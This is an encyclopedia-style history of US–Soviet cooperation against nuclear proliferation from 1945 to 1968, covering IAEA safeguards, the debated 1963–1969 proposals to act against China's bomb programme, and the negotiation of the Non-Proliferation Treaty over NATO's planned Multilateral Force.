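# United States–Soviet cooperation against nuclear proliferation during the Cold War

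## How nuclear weapons had spread by 1963 and what each superpower feared

From 1963 until the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while each kept building up its own arsenal. The best-known result is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which permits five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. The two governments also agreed on rules for selling nuclear equipment, restrained some of their own allies and, in 1977, shared secret intelligence about a South African test site. In *Once and Future Partners*, a volume of seven case studies, Potter and Bidgood (2018) trace this cooperation to a belief among leaders in both capitals that proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, would serve neither country. That is probably right, but it is too general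 to explain why the two powers stopped some weapons programs and let others succeed. It also does not settle whether two competitors can enforce on others a limit that they do not accept themselves.

### The two routes to a bomb

Every nuclear weapon needs a core of material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. The two practical choices are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and the United States used one bomb of each kind against Japan in August 1945. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Fischer notes in his history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, that the designers trusted this mechanism enough to use it untested. The Nagasaki bomb used shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, which was harder to do, and its designers had tested the method in the New Mexico desert about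 three weeks earlier.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. The same kind of plant can do both. Natural uranium holds roughly 139 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. An ideal plant removes 115 of them to make 4 percent reactor fuel, and only about 24 more to reach 90 percent. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment work for a bomb before breaking any promise.

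Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel among intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing dissolves that fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. A country with a reactor but no reprocessing plant cannot use its plutonium in a weapon.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American study of March 1946, counted three activities as dangerous: supplying raw materials, producing plutonium and uranium-235, and making weapons from them (passage reproduced in Nuclear Policy 101, a 2025 set of teaching slides). In principle, a government that wants to stop a bomb could intervene at any of these stages. The United States tried to control raw materials. With Britain and Canada, it bought nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc for several years, until South Africa sold a large quantity to France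 in 1963 without requiring inspection. Weapon-making was also hard to control because, as Fischer puts it, copying a simple device became largely an engineering job once the basic discoveries were public. The enrichment and reprocessing plants that produce uranium-235 and plutonium were a more practical target. They are large, expensive and hard to build without help, so a handful of suppliers could hope to control them.

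### What safeguards can and cannot detect

The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and watch sensitive areas with cameras. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines the measures they use. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. The conversion time is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

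| Material in the state's hands | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

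The right-hand column explains much of the later diplomacy. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. If a country diverts used fuel, foreign governments still have some weeks or months to react after the diversion is detected. If it diverts separated plutonium, even perfectly honest inspections may not detect the diversion until the bomb parts are nearly finished. Suppliers therefore came to prefer that buyers have no reprocessing or enrichment plants, even inspected ones.

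These thresholds are open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. Its threshold therefore partly reflects how much inspection member states will pay for.

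Cheating can also defeat the accounts. The IAEA lists false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection, and it claims to offer credible assurance but never "absolute assurance". Safeguards in the early 1960s had a much larger gap, because agreements covered only particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel, and a state could build a second plant that inspectors had no right to enter. Full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, came later. Even under these, the agency looked mainly at the sites that governments declared, until the discovery of hidden work in several countries led it to change its methods in the 1990s. An inspector who finds something missing can only report it, and any pressure has to come from governments.

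### From one nuclear power to four

For the first few years after 1945, Washington and Moscow both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and neither talked about stopping their spread. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and punish violators, with no veto for any power. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own.

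During those failed talks, in June 1947, the Soviet Union proposed a system of national reports and international inspection. Fischer likens it to the system that the superpowers asked other countries to accept twenty years later in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The large difference is that the 1947 system would also have applied to the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington and its allies rejected the controls as inadequate. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, finding that inspection alone could not make national nuclear programmes safe.

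Congress tried to preserve the American monopoly through secrecy. The McMahon Act of 1946 barred the exchange of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy, including with wartime partners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, and other officials thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. It took four years, testing its first device in August 1949. Britain followed in October 1952 and France in February 1960, bringing the number of nuclear powers to four, three of them members of NATO.

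### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

After denial had failed, President Dwight Eisenhower tried nearly the opposite. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations General Assembly that the knowledge several nations now possessed would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a bank under a new international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The stockpiles would shrink if the contributions grew. The plan was appealing because it could start small and without a worldwide inspection system, the issue over which every earlier plan had failed.

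Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official who was present, later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the physics better. According to Smith's account in Fischer, when the Soviets asked how Washington meant to prevent that spread, the Americans could reply only that "ways could be found".

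After almost a year of fruitless approaches to Moscow, the United States drafted a statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with seven friendly governments, according to the American envoy's report on the negotiations, a copy of which is at the National Security Archive. This seems to have moved the Soviet leadership, which did not want the Americans to proceed without it. In July 1955 it joined the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. Seventy states signed the statute on 26 October 1956, and the IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957).

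The new agency had two jobs, to promote nuclear energy and to see that nobody used its help for military purposes. American officials knew that these conflicted. In 1956 they considered dropping Atoms for Peace, but John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that the technology would spread anyway, through suppliers who worried less about bombs. The agency's statute was correspondingly mild. A state that took nothing from the agency did not have to accept its inspectors, and India, with some Soviet support, worked to weaken the safeguards further. The fuel bank never became important, partly because many members of Congress preferred to choose America's customers themselves.

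Reactors spread mostly by direct deals, and the two superpowers competed for them. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records one participant who dreaded the consequences if the Soviets got ahead in power reactors. By Fischer's count, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had them with 26 by 1968. American contracts generally included safeguards, which the IAEA was to take over in time. Soviet contracts required buyers to promise peaceful use and return the used fuel, but did not provide for inspections. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, France published the method of reprocessing, which had been a close secret. Enrichment and the construction of the bomb itself were then the only major processes still secret.

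### Kennedy's forecast

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4 by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then spoke of a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear powers.

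Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Kennedy's figure of twenty-five was a warning of what could happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and he gave it in defence of a treaty he hoped to get through the Senate. The gap between nine and twenty-five is therefore not a reliable measure of what superpower cooperation achieved. Fischer, writing in the 1990s, thought that 40 to 50 countries had the skill to build a simple device and that most held back for political reasons, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some of them would surely have held back whatever Washington and Moscow did.

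### What Washington feared

American officials worried first about losing influence over their allies. A country with its own bomb would rely less on American nuclear protection and so have less reason to listen to American advice. They saw France as an example. At one press conference in January 1963, President Charles de Gaulle turned down an American offer of missiles and vetoed Britain's entry into the European Common Market.

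They also feared being dragged into a nuclear war someone else had started. The United States had promised to defend dozens of countries. If one of them fired a few nuclear weapons at the Soviet Union, Soviet commanders might not wait to find out whose they were, and the United States would have to fight a war it had not chosen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said publicly in 1962 that small independent nuclear forces were dangerous for similar reasons. Kennedy argued more broadly that peoples are reluctant to accept defeat, so if nuclear weapons spread around the world, a losing side would eventually be tempted to use one. He added that even a crude weapon might have two or three times the power of those dropped on Japan.

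### What Moscow feared

Soviet leaders shared both worries. Their quarrel with China was showing how little a large ally might obey them. In 1958 China had shelled Quemoy, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan. The shelling brought American warships to the area and obliged Moscow to threaten retaliation on China's behalf.

But West Germany worried Soviet leaders most. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, in a war that killed some 27 million Soviet citizens. West Germany had joined NATO in 1955, and it recognised neither the communist East German state nor the post-war border with Poland. Soviet leaders feared that it would press its claims harder if it had nuclear weapons. In 1954 West Germany had promised not to make such weapons on its own soil, but it made that promise to its Western allies, and the wording did not rule out getting them some other way. American warheads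 for West German aircraft and missiles were already in the country, under American guard.

The superpowers' fears differed in a way that left room for a bargain. Washington worried in general about many countries, most of them friendly, while Moscow's fears centered on a single country, over which Washington had more influence than anyone else.

### Why fear alone did not produce cooperation

Each power could also gain by arming its allies, because a well-armed ally ties down the enemy's forces and costs less to defend. The United States had shared weapon designs with Britain since 1958 and had agreed in December 1962 to sell it missiles for submarines. Kennedy spoke hopefully of a planned NATO nuclear force on the same evening he made his forecast. The Soviet Union had until recently been helping China develop a bomb.

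Even a power that gave up such gains faced a harder problem. Suppose Washington threatens to cut off arms or money to a client state unless it closes its bomb programme. The client can turn to Moscow, which then easily gains a new friend. Washington, foreseeing this, may decide to look away. Moscow faces the same problem with its own clients, and John Hall had argued along similar lines for continuing to sell reactors. Pressure on a hold-out (a state that refuses to give up its weapons option) is worthwhile only if the rival declines to exploit it. A shared dislike of proliferation does not guarantee that, since each side might still prefer to leave the unpleasant work to the other.

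### Four grades of cooperation

In *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, published by War on the Rocks, Potter and Bidgood list the exchange of sensitive intelligence, the drafting of treaties, common export rules and regular consultations among the forms of cooperation. Consultation is better seen as the means by which the two powers did the rest. Their cooperation falls into four grades, ordered roughly by how much each had to trust the other.

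- Parallel restraint: each power limits its own exports or holds back its own allies, with no agreement between them. This is the weakest evidence of cooperation, since each might have done the same alone.
- Joint rule-making: the two negotiate a common text, such as a treaty or an export list, and bring other states to accept it. Each gives up some freedom to make exceptions for its friends.
- Shared intelligence: one power tells the other what it knows about a third country's programme, at the risk of exposing how it found out.
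- Joint pressure: both lean on the same hold-out for the same purpose, by agreement or at least with each other's knowledge, and neither offers it shelter from the other.

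## American and Soviet soundings about stopping China's bomb, 1963–1969

Between May 1963 and September 1964, American officials suggested several times that the two powers act together on the Chinese nuclear programme. This would have been joint pressure, the most demanding of the four grades of cooperation, but Soviet officials would not discuss it. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat raised the idea of a strike, and the Americans declined. Almost all the evidence comes from American files, including American notes of what Soviet officials said, so it shows much more clearly what American officials wanted than why Soviet officials refused.

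### Soviet aid to China and its end

Mao Zedong, China's leader, authorised a full nuclear weapons effort in January 1955, when the Soviet Union was his ally. According to a Chinese government statement of August 1963, the two countries signed an agreement on "new technology for national defense" on 15 October 1957, and Moscow cancelled it on 20 June 1959, refusing to supply a sample atomic bomb or the data for making one. Soviet leaders replied that Beijing was publishing defence secrets and distorting the facts, but they did not deny the charge, as Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, noticed at the time. Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, suggested that Moscow had made the promise in exchange for Chinese loyalty. Mao had helped Moscow through the upheavals in Poland and Hungary in 1956, and Soviet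 leaders may have thought that China lacked the industry to do much with a bomb design. Less than a month before signing the agreement, they had proposed at the United Nations that nuclear powers hand no weapons to other states.

The Soviet Union did give China some real help. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, the fullest study of the American side, report that Soviet engineers helped plan a plutonium complex, though Moscow had delivered none of the complex's key components when the aid stopped. Hughes judged that the withdrawal of Soviet specialists in July and August 1960 was probably the heaviest blow to the programme. But China kept what it had already received, and a research site near Beijing with a Soviet-supplied reactor later made ten tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, for a plant at Lanzhou.

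In August 1963, Soviet leaders explained their change of course by saying they could not oppose a West German bomb while supplying a Chinese one. They were defending themselves in a public quarrel, so they may have come up with this reason afterwards. The events also suggest that a supplier who withdraws loses influence over the client and recovers neither the plants nor the knowledge. This lesson is an inference, since none of these documents shows Soviet leaders stating it, but the fuel rules Moscow later adopted for its other allies are consistent with it.

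### Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev

Kennedy raised China's nuclear ambitions with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, at Vienna in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. By January 1963 Kennedy was more insistent. McGeorge Bundy, his national security assistant, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready for "some form of action" if Beijing did not stop. Averell Harriman, who had dealt with Stalin during the war, then wrote to Kennedy proposing an understanding with Moscow that covered both Germany and China. He thought that if the two powers agreed on a nuclear test ban, they could compel China to stop, by threatening its facilities if necessary.

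In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, examined options ranging from propaganda through blockade and sabotage to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. They thought overt force "unrealistic" because China could sign a test ban under pressure and then break it. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, a collection of the declassified papers, Burr and Richelson (2001) note that the chiefs rated joint measures with Moscow the "best means" of getting Chinese compliance. However, the chiefs doubted that Moscow would take part.

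On 17 May Bundy invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to a "private and serious exchange of views" on the subject. Dobrynin turned the conversation to the Multilateral Force, the planned NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a part in decisions on nuclear weapons. He said the plan did not make it easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, understood this as a hint. He drafted a paper with options ranging from joint persuasion to joint air strikes, and warned that Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the NATO fleet. Kennedy raised that trade at a cabinet meeting, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and the president did not pursue it.

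William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, later recalled Kennedy thinking aloud about an "anonymous airplane", American or Soviet, that could destroy the Chinese plants. Foster himself once spoke of an "accidental drop". Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) says this presumably meant a bombing, but cautions that any discussion of the idea is missing from the record.

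In July 1963 Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a message dated 15 July, Kennedy told him to stress that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was also to explore whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent such a force.

Harriman saw Khrushchev that afternoon. He reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that when he asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Later Harriman said he wanted to discuss what would happen when China exploded its bomb. Khrushchev did not think this would be useful. He said that testing a bomb was different from producing weapons, and that "so far" only the United States and the Soviet Union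 had been able to accumulate them. He conceded that his party differed with the Chinese over nuclear war, then joked that Harriman wanted him expelled from the party, because people could say that a capitalist was supporting his views.

Nothing in this record shows Harriman asking about an attack. Kennedy's message is dated the day of the meeting, so Harriman may not have had it yet. On 18 July Harriman wrote in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had pressed both Khrushchev and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, about China, "so far without anything to show for it". Harriman and Khrushchev met again on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the test ban, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Burr and Richelson write that Khrushchev then rejected the idea that a nuclear China could threaten his country. He said that having the bomb would make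 Beijing "more restrained", since those without it shouted the loudest.

Historians still disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Some read his instruction as an opening to joint military measures if political ones failed, while others think he had nothing specific in mind. Bundy later called the White House discussions "talk, not serious planning or real intent". This seems only partly right, because on 31 July a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a contingency plan to attack China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons, and in September American officials discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. However, no document shows that Kennedy decided to attack.

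Harriman came to suspect that Khrushchev was using the test ban to put pressure on China. If nearly every country signed, a Chinese refusal would isolate Beijing among the poorer states whose support it was seeking. The foreign editor of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should be induced to join. By September Hughes had also concluded that Moscow was using the treaty this way. Burr and Richelson, by contrast, argue that Khrushchev could not agree to isolate Beijing while France also stayed out. These views may be closer than they look, because Khrushchev could accept joint rule-making, promoting a general rule that China would break and defending it as a step towards peace, while refusing joint pressure on China or private talks with the Americans about it.

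### The approach to Dobrynin in September 1964

After Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, President Lyndon Johnson inherited the military plans and a much calmer assessment by Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. Robert Johnson had argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China and it could not reply in kind. In April 1964 he completed a study of ways to attack the programme. It found that destroying the targets completely from the air would take too many American sorties. Taiwan could not mount a raid without visible American help, and the United States had no suitable agents in China. A team of 100 saboteurs dropped from the air could badly damage a plant without destroying it. Even a successful attack might delay the programme by only four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground.

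American analysts also misidentified the source of China's bomb material. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they thought they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou. Baotou was actually a fuel-component plant, and the uranium for the bomb came from Lanzhou, which produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left China's stock of bomb material untouched. As late as August, the CIA described Lanzhou as behind schedule and expected no test before the end of the year.

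By September, satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. On 15 September the president's chief advisers decided that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open a joint warning with Moscow, or even an agreement to "cooperate in preventive military action", and Johnson agreed that Rusk should raise the matter with Dobrynin. No American record of such a conversation survives.

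Bundy met Dobrynin on 25 September 1964. Burr and Richelson, who quote from Bundy's memorandum, report that he again proposed a "private and serious talk". Dobrynin spoke openly about the depth of the quarrel with China and blamed Mao's "personal megalomania". But he took the Chinese bomb for granted. He said that it had no importance against either superpower and that its psychological effect in Asia did not matter to his government. China tested its bomb three weeks later, on 16 October.

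Burr and Richelson conclude that this answer effectively settled the argument over whether to attack. That seems right for a joint operation, but Johnson's advisers had already rejected acting alone ten days earlier. Johnson was also campaigning as the peace candidate and did not want a war with China over Vietnam. It is unclear whether he expected anything from Dobrynin.

### The question from Moscow in 1969

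Five years after the American soundings, the Soviet Union made its own. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969 and clashed again on the Xinjiang border in August. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

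Davydov was a junior diplomat, and his question was not a formal proposal. Soviet leaders may have been preparing a strike, or they may have wanted word of one to frighten Beijing into talks. Burr and Richelson, whose study ends in 1964 and mentions this episode only in passing, leave open whether Moscow intended to attack.

Four days before the lunch, according to the memoirs of his adviser Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon had already told the National Security Council that letting the Soviet Union "smash" China would be against American interests. In September Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson said publicly that Washington would not exploit the quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a major war. Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing, and a China strong enough to worry Moscow was useful to him. State Department specialists on the Soviet Union had made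 a similar argument in October 1963, writing that a small Chinese nuclear force might deter Soviet pressure without threatening the United States. The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that Nixon seriously considered giving a Soviet strike tacit support, though he did not act on the idea.

### Why the soundings failed

Burr and Richelson favour an explanation based on Khrushchev's position in the communist world. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow when Harriman was there, and some Soviet leaders were unhappy about the quarrel. If word had leaked that Khrushchev was talking to Americans about action against a fellow communist state, the damage could have been severe. His joke about expulsion suggests he had thought of this. The explanation also fits 1969, when open fighting had left little communist solidarity to protect. It fits September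 1964 less well, because Dobrynin freely admitted the split and still refused to talk.

There is better direct evidence for distrust over West Germany, since Dobrynin cited the NATO fleet in May 1963. Harriman expected the same objection in Moscow and cut short his talks on the spread of nuclear weapons partly to avoid it. Nobody found out whether Moscow would have helped against China if the United States gave up the fleet, because Rusk's objection kept Kennedy from offering that trade. Dobrynin could have been using the fleet as an excuse. In September 1964, as far as Burr and Richelson's account shows, he instead said that the Chinese bomb was unimportant.

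Soviet officials may have meant what they said. Hughes thought that Soviet leaders sincerely opposed a Chinese bomb, and might even dread it, but expected China to take a very long time to build a serious arsenal. The two governments never seem to have wanted action badly enough at the same time. In 1963 Washington was more alarmed than Moscow admitted to being, but by 1969 Moscow was much more alarmed than Washington.

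Doubt that force would work explains American caution better than it explains Soviet refusal. The Joint Chiefs and Robert Johnson both recorded such doubts, which made it harder for Washington to act without a partner. Burr and Richelson's study contains no comparable Soviet assessment from 1963 or 1964. If the 1969 question was serious, Soviet leaders were by then willing to consider attacking a Chinese programme that was larger than before and already had bombs.

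China's size made any attempt to stop its bomb more dangerous. Its plants lay deep inland, and it could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. The difficulty described earlier, in which a state under pressure from one superpower turns to the other, hardly applied, because China had broken with both. But this also left the superpowers with little to take away. Moscow had already withdrawn its experts and Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing, so a joint threat would have had to be mainly a threat of war.

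## Negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965–1968

The two governments never agreed on action against China, but they did agree on a treaty to bar nearly all other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Reaching agreement took almost three years from the first formal drafts, and most of the argument was about West Germany, which was not at the negotiations. Moscow wanted the treaty to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons in any form, while Washington wanted it to leave NATO's nuclear defences unchanged.

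### The Irish resolution and the Geneva committee

The idea of a treaty came from Ireland. On 4 December 1961 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1665, an Irish proposal for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to give up control of them or pass on the information needed to make them. All other states would promise not to make or acquire them. The United States could accept the word "control" because American troops guarded the warheads it kept in Europe. But the resolution did not settle who would control a weapon that several allies owned together.

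The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which began meeting in Geneva in March 1962, did the detailed work. It had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither. France never took its seat, and neither German state had one. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee jointly, which gave them a good deal of control over its timetable. In March 1967, for example, they suspended its meetings for eight weeks so that Washington could consult its allies. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque 2017) gives the fullest account of the bargaining from the American and NATO files. Alberque, then a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, is defending the alliance against a Russian charge that it breaks the treaty.

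By April 1963, American officials had concluded that no treaty could succeed unless the two powers approved it first. That month Rusk gave Dobrynin a three-article draft, with a note saying that NATO or the Warsaw Pact could still set up a nuclear force of its own. Dobrynin rejected this. He did not object to NATO's existing arrangements, but he feared that in a joint force West Germany would begin by asking for majority voting, which would remove the American veto.

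### The Multilateral Force

The United States had kept nuclear weapons in Europe since 1954, and by 1960 it had thousands there. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, many Europeans doubted that an American president would still defend them if Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Washington worried that some allies, above all West Germany, would respond by building their own bombs.

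The Multilateral Force was meant to give NATO allies a substitute for nuclear weapons of their own. In December 1960 the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, offered NATO five submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles. In February 1963 Kennedy changed the plan to surface ships. Crews from several countries would man them, allies would share ownership, and the missiles could not be fired without American consent. According to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025), a Russian account of the talks, only West Germany strongly supported the scheme. Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defence minister, had described nuclear weapons as the decisive mark of sovereignty.

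Soviet leaders saw German sailors on missile ships as a first step towards a German bomb. Khrushchev was more flexible in private than his government's protests suggested. Alberque cites a memorandum of 2 October 1963 in which Moscow told its allies that it would not oppose NATO's nuclear arrangements as long as a treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, was furious and demanded an explicit ban on multilateral forces. East Germany asked Moscow at least to keep up its public opposition. The historian Hal Brands, whose 2007 article Alberque draws on, also stresses this pressure from the smaller communist states. The pressure increased after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, because one of the complaints against him was that he had been too accommodating to the Americans.

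By late 1964, the proposed Multilateral Force faced opposition within NATO. France objected that it would strengthen American leadership and pressed Bonn to stay out. Ludwig Erhard, the West German chancellor, alarmed the other allies by saying that Bonn and Washington might share nuclear weapons on their own if NATO could not agree. Britain proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, built largely from British and American submarines and bombers. Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defense minister, joked that this nonexistent fleet had "torpedoed another fleet that had not sailed". In December 1964, President Johnson ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies to accept the Multilateral Force. He leaked the order to a newspaper so that Moscow and his own State Department would notice.

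A month later the Gilpatric Committee (1965), which Johnson had appointed after China's test, urged him to seek formal agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, influence individual governments and set an example through American policy. Meanwhile, McNamara was looking for something else to offer West Germany. In mid-1965 he proposed a NATO committee in which allies would discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons, without owning any. Officials came to call this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of ships and missiles. It led in December 1966 to the Nuclear Planning Group, in which West Germany had a permanent seat.

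The Multilateral Force was therefore already unlikely to go ahead when Washington traded it away. The concession still mattered to Moscow because the United States had not formally dropped the idea. Some State Department officials kept promoting it after Johnson's order, apparently without his knowledge.

### The rival drafts of 1965

The United States submitted its first full draft treaty to the Geneva committee on 17 August 1965. The draft barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, directly or through an alliance, and from adding to the number of states or organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". A NATO fleet under an American veto would break neither rule, since no single ally would control the missiles and the fleet could not fire them without American consent. The Soviet delegation complained that this gap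 would allow a whole fleet with hundreds of nuclear missiles.

The Soviet draft followed on 24 September. It denied non-nuclear states any right to take part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. It also forbade handing weapons, or control over their placement and use, to the soldiers of such states, even when they served under an alliance's command. These terms would have stopped the Multilateral Force and might also have ended the existing arrangements for American warheads on West German and other allied aircraft and missiles.

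Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff told Bundy in October 1965 that, without some clear understanding, he would read the Soviet draft as a ban on NATO's existing arrangements. He also saw a possible deal in which Moscow would drop that language if Washington dropped the fleet. Later that month, Rusk asked Dobrynin whether the draft was aimed at existing arrangements, and Dobrynin replied that it was aimed only at proliferation.

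The General Assembly set aside the resolutions each power had submitted and in November voted 93 to 0, with 5 abstentions, to adopt one written by the committee's eight non-aligned members. Resolution 2028 called for a treaty without "loop-holes" and for an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Both powers accepted the text but interpreted it differently. Soviet officials cited the wording on loop-holes against NATO, while Rusk cited it to Dobrynin as a reason to agree quickly.

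In January 1966 Alexei Kosygin, the new Soviet premier, wrote to Johnson that West Germany's real aim was to possess nuclear weapons, and that even an "atomic committee" could serve that aim. Johnson replied that proliferation happened when a non-nuclear nation gained its own nuclear capability, or the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear nation's explicit agreement at the time. He would not sign anything that stopped allies from helping in their own defence in other ways.

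Congress was also narrowing the Johnson administration's choices. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who later wrote a history of the treaty, concluded from the debate on Senator John Pastore's resolution that the Senate would not let American weapons go to any multilateral force. In June 1966 Dobrynin told Foster that Moscow was not troubled by NATO's existing arrangements or by fuller consultation. He wanted to be sure that West Germany could never fire a weapon on its own.

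### The Rusk–Gromyko bargain

Rusk and Gromyko met in New York on 22 September 1966, during the General Assembly. A Soviet summary of their talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), survives alongside the American notes. Rusk said the two governments should agree at once, because some countries were already in the "seventh month of nuclear pregnancy". India was asking to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, and others wanted disarmament or protection first. Gromyko also worried about delay and called some of India's conditions impossible.

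Gromyko then asked repeatedly whether the treaty would ban transfers to alliances as well as to individual states. Rusk did not answer directly, but he said that the United States and NATO had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. He had asked that this remark stay out of the official record, but the Soviet note-taker wrote it down.

The timing was delicate because Erhard was about to visit Washington. The day after the first meeting, the Soviet delegation publicly accused the West of leaving loopholes for West Germany, which angered Rusk. But at their next meeting, on 24 September, Gromyko made the most important concession when he said that he would not ask for a treaty article on consultation within alliances and that the treaty should list only what it prohibited. Foster told the Soviet side that its wording did not conflict with American law but was politically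 difficult, because an open ban on an alliance force would "rub salt in the wound". He suggested forbidding transfer to anyone "whomsoever", a word that could cover an alliance without naming one.

Two days later Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer, provided Germans knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy. A working group of three Americans and three Soviets then went through the text word by word. They compared a ban that named alliances, one that named no recipient, and one that covered "any recipient whatsoever". The Soviet members dropped their language on "participation" and "access" and their proposed bans on training allied forces and placing weapons on allied soil. Gromyko still wanted the text to name alliances, not just cover them through an agreed interpretation, but by December the two sides had settled on "any recipient whatsoever".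 Selezneva credits Gromyko with proposing that phrase, but the Soviet summary suggests that the idea began with Foster and Gromyko at first resisted it.

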